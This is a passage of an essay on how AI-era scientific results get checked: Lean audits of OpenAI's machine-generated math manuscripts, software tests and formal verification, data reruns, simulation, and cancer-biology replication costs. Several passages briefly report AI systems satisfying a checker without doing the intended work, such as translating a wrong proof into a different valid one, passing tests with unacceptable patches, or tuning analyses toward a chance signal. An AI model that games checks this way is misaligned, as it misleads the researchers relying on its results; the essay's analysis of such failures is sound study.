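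Kallel and El Louadi downloaded the files and found 20.6 megabytes of proofs and 55.6 kilobytes of statements, which OpenAI had put in separate files. Someone who trusts the kernel therefore needs to read only the statements, about a quarter of one percent of the material. All the proofs were complete and used only Lean's three standard axioms, and OpenAI had made it easy to check them with a second, independent kernel.

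The statements were short but contained 218 purpose-made definitions for 38 theorems. The files could use Lean's shared library, Mathlib, but often defined their own versions of the central concepts. The statement on spherical codes needs 60 such definitions, and the one on the closest vector problem needs 40, including its own definitions of Turing machines and the complexity class NP. The result on multicolour Ramsey numbers needs only three. A purpose-made definition has no earlier users for a reader to rely on, as a library definition does, so someone has to compare it with the textbook. An error in it would change the meaning of every theorem that uses it.

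The Lean file that disproves a conjecture of the mathematician Alain Connes is 223 lines long. Kallel and El Louadi estimate that the right reader could get through it in an afternoon, but few people qualify. The reader must specialize in von Neumann algebras (algebras of operators on infinite-dimensional spaces), read Lean fluently, and be willing to spend days judging a company's work. One of the file's definitions, of a rigidity condition called property (T), covers only spaces on the same level as the group in Lean's hierarchy of sizes. The restriction is probably harmless, but Lean does not check this, and only someone who knows the subject can.

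A public dispute over the disproof began within a day. A critic argued that the groups in OpenAI's construction fail one of the conjecture's conditions, that every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates. A mathematician at OpenAI answered, others found an apparent error in the critique, and the critique looked machine-written. Four weeks later, Kallel and El Louadi knew of no specialist who had publicly read the statement and given a verdict. They take no side and argue that reading the statement could not settle the matter.

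By their own description, however, Lean had already settled the argument about the lemmas. They report that the formal statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way. Lean's kernel would therefore have rejected the proof if the groups failed the condition, or if the proof had applied a lemma to a construction it did not fit. A specialist still has to check the rest of the file's 22 definitions.

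Kallel and El Louadi contrast this with May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Five mathematicians published a shorter, human-checked version of the argument on the same day, presumably after seeing it in advance, and the result entered the literature within weeks. In August, however, OpenAI labelled the formal files "agent-reviewed" in its metadata. Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge that two cases from one company prove little, and a person may also have read the files despite the label.

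They give a more general explanation for the difference. A referee who works through a proof line by line has to understand the objects in it, and so usually notices if the theorem proved is not the one claimed. When a kernel checks the proof instead, someone has to check this separately. That task is also less rewarding, because an auditor who reads only the statement learns no new technique.

### The 722 manuscripts of October 2026

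OpenAI made a far larger release on 6 October 2026, putting 722 manuscripts on 372 problems in a public repository. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given its unreleased model about 4,000 problems. In the August release, OpenAI had not stated how many problems the model had tried, an omission that Kallel and El Louadi had criticised.

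OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing effort per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's product for demanding questions. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that this would cost between $100 and $1,000. Most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). At least one took much more: a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8.

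The 372 problems are about 9% of those posed. Leech and colleagues report that, by OpenAI's own breakdown, 63% of the 372 were fully solved and another 27% were solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems posed. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

Leech and colleagues found that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate, a formal proof that anyone can rerun. DeMillo and Lipton, writing in November, cite 162 machine-verified papers. That is 22% of the manuscripts but 44% of the problems, so the 162 and the 42% probably both count problems. About 210 problems still had no certificate then. OpenAI has promised to add more certificates as it obtains them, and said the manuscripts in the repository were at different stages of verification. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, quotes OpenAI's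 warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew the three on 7 October because of a single sign error. The error invalidated the argument in one of them and a construction that the other two took from it. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 further repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level. That makes 17 corrections in four days, or about 2% of the 722 manuscripts. This figure is a poor guide to the final error rate, because nobody could have read more than a small part of the collection in that time.

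On the same date, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. They were more confident about the zeta function result. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the library's definition of the function, and someone outside OpenAI had already rerun the check. Almost anyone with some training in number theory and Lean could compare those nine lines with the claim. The formal statement for spherical codes involves 60 definitions, a difference unrelated to how hard the theorems were to prove.

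### When the written proof and the formal proof differ

Even when a formal statement is faithful and its formal proof is valid, the written proof that mathematicians go on to read and cite may still be unchecked. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compare the formal and written proofs of one of OpenAI's best-known results, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but object to the inference that the written proof must therefore be right.

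Bastounis and colleagues use a small example to show that Lean can accept a proof even when the argument it was meant to translate is wrong. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave a chatbot a false proof of this claim that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, which is −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial is 1. When they asked the chatbot to write that argument in Lean, it returned a correct proof with the correct factors. Lean accepted it, and a user who looked only at the result would have concluded that the original argument was sound.

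In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma bounds the first m derivatives of a function by the first m + 4 derivatives of another. The corresponding Lean theorem requires the first m + 5, so it is weaker because it uses more information about the second function to reach the same conclusion. The Lean version of a bound on the effect of pressure depends on a quantity that does not appear in the paper's version, and has a different proof. An AI model asked to look for such discrepancies reported each of these within about three and a half minutes, but Bastounis and colleagues took much longer to confirm them by hand.

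This does not cast doubt on the theorem, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written lemmas are false. But only the written argument supports the four-derivative bound, and a referee needs to check that argument like any other. A mathematician who wants to use the bound elsewhere would be safer citing the five-derivative version or formalising the stronger four-derivative one.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is in general harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, so their result rules out a perfect translator for all possible texts. It has less force for the texts mathematicians actually write, most of which are not deeply ambiguous. The result would apply to any algorithmic translator, but the procedure they criticise has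 a simpler weakness. An AI system that only has to make Lean accept a proof is not required to keep the original argument, and abandoning a wrong argument helps it succeed.

### Attention as the scarce check

DeMillo and Lipton go further and deny that a machine-checked proof nobody can read is a proof at all. In 1979 they and Alan Perlis similarly argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because many people read, criticise, simplify and reuse it. On this view, proofs get checked through the attention other people give them. OpenAI's October release made proofs almost effortless to produce without adding any attention, so DeMillo and Lipton call it "industrial pollution" of mathematics. They report that mathematicians have had to spend days on the definitions to check whether the model had answered the right question.

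Their historical example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. Euler tacitly assumed that a solid has no holes. A picture frame gives 0 instead of 2, and a cube with a cavity inside gives 4. Mathematicians took about a hundred years more to find a definition of "polyhedron" that excludes such cases. The example shows that definitions can be harder to get right than proofs. This problem is older than computers, and Lean might have exposed it sooner, because Euler would have had to define "polyhedron" to state the theorem formally.

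Other parts of DeMillo and Lipton's argument have held up less well. Lean has accepted proofs about Navier–Stokes and the zeta function, although they predict that a formal prover will always report failure on truly interesting theorems. OpenAI's withdrawals are better evidence for formalising the remaining manuscripts than for their claim that machine checking is fragile, because a proof assistant's kernel catches sign errors that break an argument.

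Machine checking still leaves the problem of understanding. DeMillo and Lipton compare a Lean certificate to a single bit of information, verified or not verified, and ask what a graduate student could learn from it. Friedman believes Lean-checked claims, but regards that belief as basically an appeal to authority until one has studied the argument and been convinced. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) adds that AI agents tend to write much longer proofs than people would and rarely tidy them up unprompted, and that it is hard to say in what sense mathematicians know a theorem if nobody has read it. These are good reasons to want readable proofs, but not to doubt the theorems, which a physicist or programmer can use without waiting for the explanation.

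DeMillo has since pointed to a larger experiment. The website Left to Solve invites people to set their AI agents to work on any of 45,232 open problems, and press reports of 1 December 2026 put the number solved at 2,616. In Number 10's *SP-03* (2026), a post on DeMillo's blog, DeMillo writes that thousands of entries accepted by the checker still need adjudication, and that "many" have already turned out to address the wrong question. DeMillo is a party to the dispute and gives no figure for "many", so the share could be a few percent or more than half. A machine-accepted entry would be worth much less if it were more than half.

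*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports a test of an AI model on 100 conjectures. The researchers credited the model with nine genuine solutions. Two more solutions answered only the question as written, which was weaker than the one the researchers had meant to ask. The researchers formalised these two as well, but counted them as failures. The count is small, but if roughly two in eleven solutions had this problem in larger collections, citing an unaudited result as the answer to a named problem would be risky, even though its formal statement would still be true.

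### Auditing a statement or refereeing a proof

A practical counterargument is that reading a statement takes far less work than reading a proof. *EconCSLib* (2026), on formalising research in economics and computation, describes Lean proofs of more than a hundred thousand lines. A separate short file contains only the definitions and theorems that appear in the paper being formalised. People compare that file with the paper, with some help from language models, and Lean checks everything else.

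Abouzaid and colleagues brought 30 experts together for two days to grade 39 AI solutions, each at most 12 pages long. If all the experts worked both days, each solution took about one and a half expert-days on average. At that rate, having experts referee the 722 October manuscripts would take about 1,100 expert-days, or five years of full-time work for one person. The true figure would be higher, because some manuscripts are far longer than 12 pages. If effort grew in proportion to length, the zeta function paper alone would take 25 expert-days.

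How much time an audit saves depends on the result. For the zeta function, reading nine lines replaces refereeing 199 pages. For a 12-page proof whose statement relies on dozens of new definitions, an audit could easily take a day or two, and a referee could have read the whole proof in the same time. Audits take longer when there are more unfamiliar definitions, and refereeing takes longer when the proof is longer, so machine checking helps most with long proofs of simply stated theorems. It would help more often if authors used library definitions where they exist, as Kallel and El Louadi recommend. New definitions could also be added to the library after an audit, so that later readers would not have to repeat it.

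Mathematics therefore has two backlogs. The first is the familiar queue of written proofs that nobody has refereed or formalised, which included about 210 of the October problems. Computing power can shorten this queue. According to the timeline kept by Lean FRO, which develops Lean, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. The theorem's original proof is long and difficult. If AI can formalise that, it can probably formalise most of the proofs in this queue, or find the errors that prevent it.

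The other backlog consists of theorems that Lean has accepted but whose statements no qualified person has compared with the original questions. Every new certificate moves a result from the first backlog to the second. These theorems are true as written, but they may not match the original questions. An audit takes hours or days, with no experiment to run and no patients to follow, and the unit distance result shows how quickly mathematicians can digest a proof they care about. The rest wait because the few people able to audit them have little reason to spend the time.

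## Software, simulations and data analyses

Most computational results are programs, statistics calculated from a dataset, or predictions from a simulation, rather than theorems. Usually nobody has written down exactly what a correct result would be. Most checks on these results take less effort than a proof but leave more doubt about whether the result is correct.

### Passing tests and being correct

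A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with an answer known in advance. It often takes a fraction of a second, so programmers can run thousands of tests after every change. Suppose a sensor takes a reading at a start time and then at regular intervals, up to but not including a stop time. A researcher writes a Python function to count the readings:

```
def count_readings(start, stop, interval):
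    return (stop - start) // interval
```

The symbol // means division with the remainder dropped. The function correctly returns 5 for readings from 0 to 10 seconds at intervals of 2. It also passes tests from 0 to 60 at intervals of 5 (12 readings) and from 3 to 12 at intervals of 3 (3 readings). In all three tests, the interval divides the time exactly. From 0 to 10 at intervals of 3, there is a remainder, and the function returns 3 although the sensor takes four readings, at 0, 3, 6 and 9 seconds. A researcher who divided the sum of those readings by 3 would get an average that was a third too high.

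A fourth test might have caught this bug, but testing cannot rule out every bug. If each of the three inputs is a 64-bit whole number, there are about 6 × 10^57 combinations to try. Programmers test the cases they think of, and someone who overlooked a case when writing the program may well overlook it again when writing the tests.

Tests can also reject correct programs. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming tasks, gives an AI system the code of an open-source project and a description of a problem. As Epoch AI explains, two sets of tests then check the system's patch, or proposed change. One set should pass only once the problem is fixed, and the other should pass both before and after the fix. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the tasks are flawed. One cause, OpenAI points out, is that programmers wrote many of these tests to confirm one particular change, so a patch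 that solves the problem another way can fail.

### Human review

METR (2026) measured how often maintainers, who decide which changes to merge into a project's code, would accept patches that pass these tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 265 test-passing patches by five AI models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The maintainers would have declined to merge roughly half of the patches, even after METR allowed for inconsistency among reviewers.

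To measure that inconsistency, METR had the maintainers review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which turns a rate of 34% into a score of 50%. The result also shows that one expert's review is far from decisive, although much of the disagreement was about finishing touches. On average, the maintainers judged the human patches to be 90% of the way to being acceptable.

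The rejection rate overstates how often test-passing code is wrong. Some of the rejected patches failed to solve the problem or broke other code, but others were only verbose or ignored the project's conventions, and such code can still produce correct results. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after feedback. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old.

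The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. They found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one problem. In this small sample, the tests were much more reliable when they rejected a patch than when they accepted one.

Review takes expert time, so computer security already has a backlog. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, people have not looked at most of the bugs reported by Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. The model's severity rating was wrong for 14 of 27 findings, and too high for 13 of those. A crash may be easy to confirm by running the program, but its severity depends on how people use the program and what an attacker would need to control first. Anthropic brought in outside security researchers to validate bugs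 as the number of findings grew.

### Proofs about programs

Formal verification replaces a list of test cases with a statement about every possible input. For the sensor function, the statement could be that the result equals the number of readings for any start time, any later stop time and any positive interval. A proof assistant then checks a proof of that statement, as it would for a theorem.

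Formal verification used to take too much labour to be practical for most software. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines to verify 8,700 lines of program, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives a proof-to-program ratio of eight to one for CompCert, a verified compiler. In July 2025, Category Labs spent four person-weeks proving one narrow property of its blockchain design, that every transaction it accepts can pay its fees. The company says it would not be surprised if AI agents could now do more than 95% of that proof.

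Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a far larger effort, in which Anthropic worked with the company Theorem and had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Fuzz tests feed a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs and check for crashes. The project turned existing fuzz tests into formal statements that no input would cause a crash. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, another proof assistant, checked them.

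Claude's proofs that 239 fuzz-test programs do not crash took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They total about 180 million lines, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports. At the seL4 team's pace of 10,000 lines per person-year, writing that many lines would take 18,000 person-years, though people would probably have found shorter proofs. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, which many programs use to read XML files.

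Each proof establishes that one test program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. It assumes a single-threaded program compiled for RISC-V chips, a fixed amount of memory, and a mathematical model of how Linux behaves. EconoTimes notes that the libraries may still have other bugs. A proof of this kind would expose the sensor function's division by zero when the interval is 0, but not its miscount, because a program can return 3 instead of 4 without crashing.

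Comparing a few weeks with 20 person-years therefore exaggerates how much the effort has fallen. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what a detailed specification requires, which is much stronger than showing that it doesn't crash. OpenNET reports one result from the Anthropic project that comes closer to this, a proof by Claude that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression method, conforms to the published standard. Even with a large allowance for the difference in what was proved, the effort has fallen enough to make proofs practical for software that nobody would have verified by hand.

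### What the proofs assume

A RISC-V proof does not apply to the x86 chips in most servers, because programs compile to different instructions on x86. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers an entire Linux process running a common type of x86 program. Zellic, a security company, believes it is the first such proof to be published. Proofs about compiled code, like this one and Anthropic's, do not have to assume that the compiler is free of bugs.

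Other proofs rely on more surrounding software. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes fuzzed a verified version of zlib and found a memory error in Lean's runtime, which the proof did not cover. The runtime is the supporting code that Lean programs need in order to run.

Sometimes only tests link a proof to the real program. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents copy functions from the standard Python interpreter into Lean and prove things about the copies. Before proving anything, the agents compared each copy with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. The project has covered about 16% of the interpreter and produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. But if a copy differs from the original only in some rare case, the tests could miss the difference, and the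 proof might not hold for the original.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it. This works if someone can state what the code should do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that writing this specification and modelling the program faithfully have become the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification services, but the Python project supports their point. As Andrews and Zhang explain, Python has no precise written definition, so in unusual cases the only reference for what the interpreter should do is what it already does. Someone auditing a formal theorem, by contrast, can compare it with a textbook.

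### Rerunning a data analysis

A specification for a data analysis could require the code to compute an average correctly, but it could not establish whether that average answers the scientific question. The usual check is computational reproduction, a more limited test in which someone reruns the original code on the original data. The computing often takes minutes or hours, but finding the right versions of old software may take a person days.

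AI agents have become good at rerunning the code behind published papers. CORE-Bench, a benchmark that researchers at Princeton University released in 2024, contains 270 tasks based on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. In the hardest version, an agent has to install the necessary software, run a paper's code and answer questions about the output. The best agent at the time succeeded on 21% of these tasks. In December 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78%, which rose to 95% after the benchmark's creators corrected errors in the automatic grading. The creators had chosen papers whose code was known to run, so these figures measure the agents' skill, not the share of published results that can be reproduced.

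A successful rerun shows that a paper's code produces the reported numbers, but not that the finding is correct. If the code used a function that overstated sensor readings, every rerun would produce the same inflated average, and the paper would still count as reproducible.

A rerun can also reproduce a result that was due to luck. Many machine-learning programs generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and You and colleagues note that results in reinforcement learning often vary widely from one seed to another. Their example is a paper reporting a gain of half a percentage point on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. A researcher who tries 20 seeds and reports the best will then beat the average run by about 0.56 points, even if the new method improves nothing. Rerunning the code with the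 published seed gives the same gain. To detect this, You and colleagues recommend that AI tools rerun such programs with many seeds and report the spread, which takes more computing but very little expert time.

They also suggest estimating κ, the decisiveness of a check, by recording how often a rerun changes a decision. The result would be hard to interpret because a rerun that confirms a sound paper changes no decision. A low figure could mean either that reruns reveal little or that most of the papers were right.

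### Auditing AI research reports

When an AI system writes a research report, someone has to check its interpretation as well as its calculations. Edison Scientific, which developed the AI research system Kosmos, published such an audit in 2025. Independent scientists assessed 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate. The figure was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis and 82.1% for statements about the literature, but only 57.9% for statements that combined evidence into an interpretation.

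Reruns can help with the first of these groups but not the last, where the errors were most common. Three reports are a small sample, and newer systems may do better. But even at an accuracy of 79.4%, a conclusion that depends on five statements would have all five right only about a third of the time, assuming errors occur independently.

Physicists face the same difficulty with AI agents that carry out entire analyses. In *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) warn that an agent may reach a statistically plausible result through incorrect physics, and that checking an agent's complex analysis can be as hard as writing one. Physics has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, because the correctness of an analysis is a matter of probability and sometimes becomes clear only in hindsight.

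They recommend blind analysis, an old safeguard in which physicists settle their methods before looking at the data that could contain a discovery. An agent would develop its analysis only on simulated data and apply it to the real data at the end, so that it couldn't keep adjusting the analysis until a chance fluctuation looked like a new particle. However, the analysis would then depend on how realistic the simulation is.

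### Simulation in place of measurement

In wireless communications, a simulation can become the standard of success. Testing a new protocol at scale takes custom hardware and a network of real devices, and the outcome may still depend on the buildings and interference at that site. Researchers therefore simulate the network, which lowers the checking cost c but, as You and colleagues argue, can also lower κ. If a field trial costs 100 times as much as a simulation, the simulation settles the question at lower cost only if its κ is more than a hundredth of the trial's.

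Once reviewers accept simulated gains as evidence, researchers have a reason to design protocols that suit the simulator, and You and colleagues expect this to worsen as the technology nears its physical limits and real improvements shrink. They present the case as an illustration and do not count the protocols that did well in simulation but failed in the field. They see a related problem in autonomous driving, where accidents are so rare that even extensive road tests may not settle a safety claim, so researchers rely on curated datasets instead.

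Particle physics relies on simulation even more heavily, and its simulations can take a lot of computing time. Grosso and colleagues report that simulating one collision in full detail takes 1 to 10 seconds, and that a comprehensive analysis may need 1 to 10 billion collisions. That is about 30 to 3,000 years of computing on a single processor. Generative AI models can produce similar data 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. But such a model imitates a simulation, which itself imitates the experiment, so physicists have to check for errors at both stages.

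If software that picks out a type of particle finds 60% of the examples instead of 80%, physicists need more data, but their conclusion is still valid as long as they know the true rate. Grosso and colleagues are more concerned about software that learns quirks of the simulation instead of differences between particles. Such software scores well on simulated test data, which has the same quirks, and then fails on real collisions in ways that standard checks may miss.

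Physicists address this by comparing the simulation with measurements from control regions, parts of the real data where they expect no new phenomenon, and correcting the simulation to match. They have to use data that played no part in training the model, and include any remaining mismatch in the final margin of error. More computing cannot remove that mismatch. If imperfect knowledge of the detector leaves a 5% uncertainty, reducing the statistical error from 1% to 0.1% lowers the combined uncertainty only from about 5.1% to 5.0%.

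A simulation that matches the data in control regions, where physicists expect nothing new, may still be wrong where they hope to find something. Grosso and colleagues point out that nobody can fully validate a method on situations not yet observed. An unexpected signal could therefore be a new particle or an error in the simulation, and physicists may need further measurements to tell which.

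## Laboratory biology

To check a claim about cells or animals, biologists usually have to grow new ones and measure them. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology provides the best record of how much work this takes. It set out in 2013 to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers, and by 2020 it had completed 50 experiments from 23 of them. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) report in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* that each experiment cost about $53,000 and that replicating a paper took 197 weeks on average, or nearly four years.

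### One check from claim to answer

The 197 weeks run from choosing a paper to getting the replication accepted for publication.

| Phase | Average weeks | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the experiments | 30 | Missing details, slow replies |
| Peer review of the plan | 19 | Reviewers' time |
| Preparing materials | 12 | Suppliers, legal agreements |
| Laboratory work | 90 | Growth, methods that fail |
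| Analysis and writing | 24 | Researchers' time |
| Peer review of the results | 22 | Reviewers' time |

No paper described any of its experiments fully enough for the team to repeat it without asking the original researchers questions. In the worst cases, the paper left out how many cancer cells to inject into each mouse and on which days to measure the tumours. The researchers were very or extremely helpful with 41% of the experiments, but with 32% they gave no help or never replied.

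The team also wanted the original data so it could calculate how many animals or cell cultures it needed for at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one reported. For 68% of the experiments, the authors shared no data, and the team often had to estimate the values from bars in published graphs. Publishing a complete protocol with each paper would have removed most of this phase, while a bigger budget would have shortened it only a little.

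Money helps more with getting materials. About 70% of the experiments needed a cell line, antibody, mouse strain or other key item that no supplier or public repository offered. The original laboratories were willing to share for 94 of these 136 experiments, but sharing can involve a legal agreement between institutions. One agreement, for a plasmid (a small ring of DNA), was still unfinished after more than a year, so the team remade the plasmid.

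The pace of laboratory work depends partly on how fast things grow. In one experiment, researchers planned to test a drug on mice injected with cancer cells engineered to glow, starting the drug once the glow reached a set brightness. The mice became ill, but the team could not detect any glow, so it never gave them the drug. The researchers then selected brighter cells, ran a pilot study to find out how long the glow took to appear, and tried again. A larger budget would have paid for more mice in each round, but the team could not plan the second round until the first had failed.

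Controls and repeats add expense but little delay, because untreated animals can grow alongside treated ones. The planned replications averaged 30 animals per experiment, compared with 24 in the originals.

Some experiments never produced an answer. To test a claim about the blood vessels of brain tumours, the team needed at least 80% of a cell population to carry an active inserted gene. Several attempts with new cells and an adjusted method fell short, and the team gave up without testing the claim. Of the 76 experiments the team started, 51 needed changes to a protocol that expert reviewers had already approved, and the team made all the necessary changes in only 21. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* describes 11 papers whose replications remained incomplete. For four of them, laboratory work began but produced no results.

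Google DeepMind says that automation cannot speed up natural processes, and this is true of each round of growth. But a round often takes only weeks, while the average replication took almost four years. Much of the delay came from missing information, paperwork, reviewing and repeated rounds, all of which better records or more staff could reduce. Technology can also make the measurements themselves cheaper. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude.

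### What the replications found

The 50 completed experiments tested 158 separate effects, such as whether a treatment shrank tumours and whether it prolonged survival. Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021) report in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* that where the original paper had found an effect, the median effect in the replications was 85% smaller. For example, a reduction of that size would shrink a difference of two standard deviations between treated and untreated mice to 0.3.

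There is no agreed test of whether a replication has succeeded, so the team applied several. One was whether the replication found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Of the positive effects, 43% passed this test, whereas the team would have expected about 87% to pass if the original results had been accurate. The team could apply five yes-or-no tests to 112 effects, and 51 of these (46%) passed at least three. Findings of no effect did better (12 of 15) than positive findings (39 of 97), partly because an experiment too noisy to detect anything will also find no effect.

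These figures cover only the quarter of the planned experiments that the team could finish, all from prominent papers from 2010 to 2012. They don't show that the other half of the findings were false. In one replication, on the bone cancer Ewing's sarcoma, the team could not get all the original cell lines and proposed substitutes. Reviewers of the plan raised no concerns, but when the replication found no significant effect, reviewers cited the substitutes as a possible reason. They may have been right, but confirming it would require another experiment. This check is expensive, at $53,000 per experiment, and its κ is well below 1.

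In *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*, the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative (2026) chose simpler experiments from a broad sample of papers rather than from the most cited ones. Each experiment used one of three common methods: a dye test on cells, a measurement of gene activity, or a maze that tests anxiety in rodents. The organisers assigned each experiment to three laboratories, which did not know the original result. Fifty-six laboratories carried out 143 of the 180 planned replications. A committee that had not seen the results then judged 90 of the replications valid, covering 45 experiments.

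Between 20% and 44% of the experiments replicated, depending on the test of success. The median difference between the two groups was 80% in the original experiments and 8% in the replications. This is a large drop, although some shrinkage is inevitable when a project selects only significant results, since luck helps some results reach significance. Measurements varied more in the replications than in the original papers, and the resulting low statistical power explains part of the failure rate. Even among experiments with adequate power, only 26% to 38% replicated.

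The laboratories also disagreed with each other, although less than with the original papers. They had no reason to favour any particular result, so much of this disagreement probably came from the difficulty of the methods. The laboratories departed from their registered protocols in 95% of the replications, most often because of problems inherent in the experiment, such as cells that would not grow under the published conditions.

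The project's budget was about $208,000, according to eLife's *Reproducibility*, an interview with the project's organisers. That is roughly $1,450 for each completed replication and $2,300 for each valid one. The ratio of the two, 63%, estimates the chance that a completed replication is usable, which is one part of κ. The full κ is lower because valid replications of the same experiment could still conflict. The cost per replication was low because the organisers had excluded any experiment expected to cost more than about $1,300 per replication, and the budget probably left out much of the researchers' time.

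Both projects fixed their methods in advance. The Brazilian team contrasts this "one-shot" approach with the usual practice of adjusting the protocol until it works when repeating another laboratory's experiment. A one-shot replication can fail for trivial reasons and so underestimate how much of the literature is sound, while adjusting the protocol until the expected result appears tends to overestimate it. The organisers told eLife that if they started again, they would let laboratories run a pilot first and would order five or six replications of each experiment instead of three. Both changes would make the results more decisive but cost more.

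Skipping the check can cost far more than doing it. Errington and colleagues cite an institute that retested more than 100 potential drugs for the nerve disease ALS in mice, after earlier mouse studies had reported benefits. None worked. Eight had already failed in clinical trials that cost millions of dollars and involved thousands of patients. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare laboratory research to a diagnostic machine that selects which treatments deserve a trial. They conclude that the machine currently selects many findings that do not replicate, but that its overall performance needs more study, including how it handles real effects that it does not select.

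### AI hypotheses at the bench

These projects tested ideas that people had already supported with experiments. A hypothesis from an AI system is usually supported only by the literature. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that this is a serious handicap, because papers omit both practical know-how and failed attempts. The cancer project is good evidence that papers omit know-how, since experienced biologists could not repeat any of 193 experiments from the papers alone. A model that has only read the papers is missing the same details.

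Even so, some AI hypotheses have done well in the laboratory. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) looked for drugs against liver fibrosis, the scarring that follows long-term damage. They asked Co-Scientist, the Google DeepMind agent from the antibiotic resistance case, how changes in the packaging and chemical marking of DNA might contribute to fibrosis. Co-Scientist suggested blocking three kinds of protein, HDAC, DNMT1 and BRD4. Gary Peltz, a Stanford researcher and co-author, chose two other targets from the literature, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4.

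The team tested all five drugs on organoids, tiny clusters of human liver cells grown from stem cells. They put liver precursor cells into small wells on day 10. On day 13 they added each drug with TGFβ, a signalling protein that causes scarring. Cells that produce collagen, the main material of scars, glowed under the microscope, so the team could follow the scarring over the next days and weeks. For comparison, some organoids received no TGFβ and others received TGFβ without a drug. Once the method existed, a round of tests took three to four weeks and could include many drugs side by side.

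Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's three targets prevented scarring without poisoning the cells: the HDAC blocker vorinostat, an approved cancer drug, and all three BRD4 blockers. The DNMT1 blocker was toxic and did not reduce scarring. Neither of Peltz's choices reduced scarring.

This is encouraging for the drugs but weak evidence that Co-Scientist chooses better than an expert. If two of the five targets work, a random pick of three would include both 30% of the time. The comparison also involved only one expert. Vorinostat was already a plausible choice, because earlier studies had found that it reduced liver fibrosis in rodents. EZH2 blockers had similar support from two mouse models, which is partly why Peltz chose them, but they failed in the organoids.

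The mouse and organoid results disagree, and it is unclear which are the better guide to patients. The organoids contain human cells but no immune cells, which are important in many liver diseases. The researchers also added the drugs at the same time as TGFβ, so the experiment tested whether the drugs prevent scarring, whereas patients usually need treatment for scars they already have.

Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, report a larger search, for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Co-Scientist considered 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, or about 78,000 pairings. Cancer specialists picked five of its top 30 suggestions for this leukaemia to test on cells in a dish, and three of the five inhibited the cells. The researchers then asked for candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence,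 and one of the three they tested worked.

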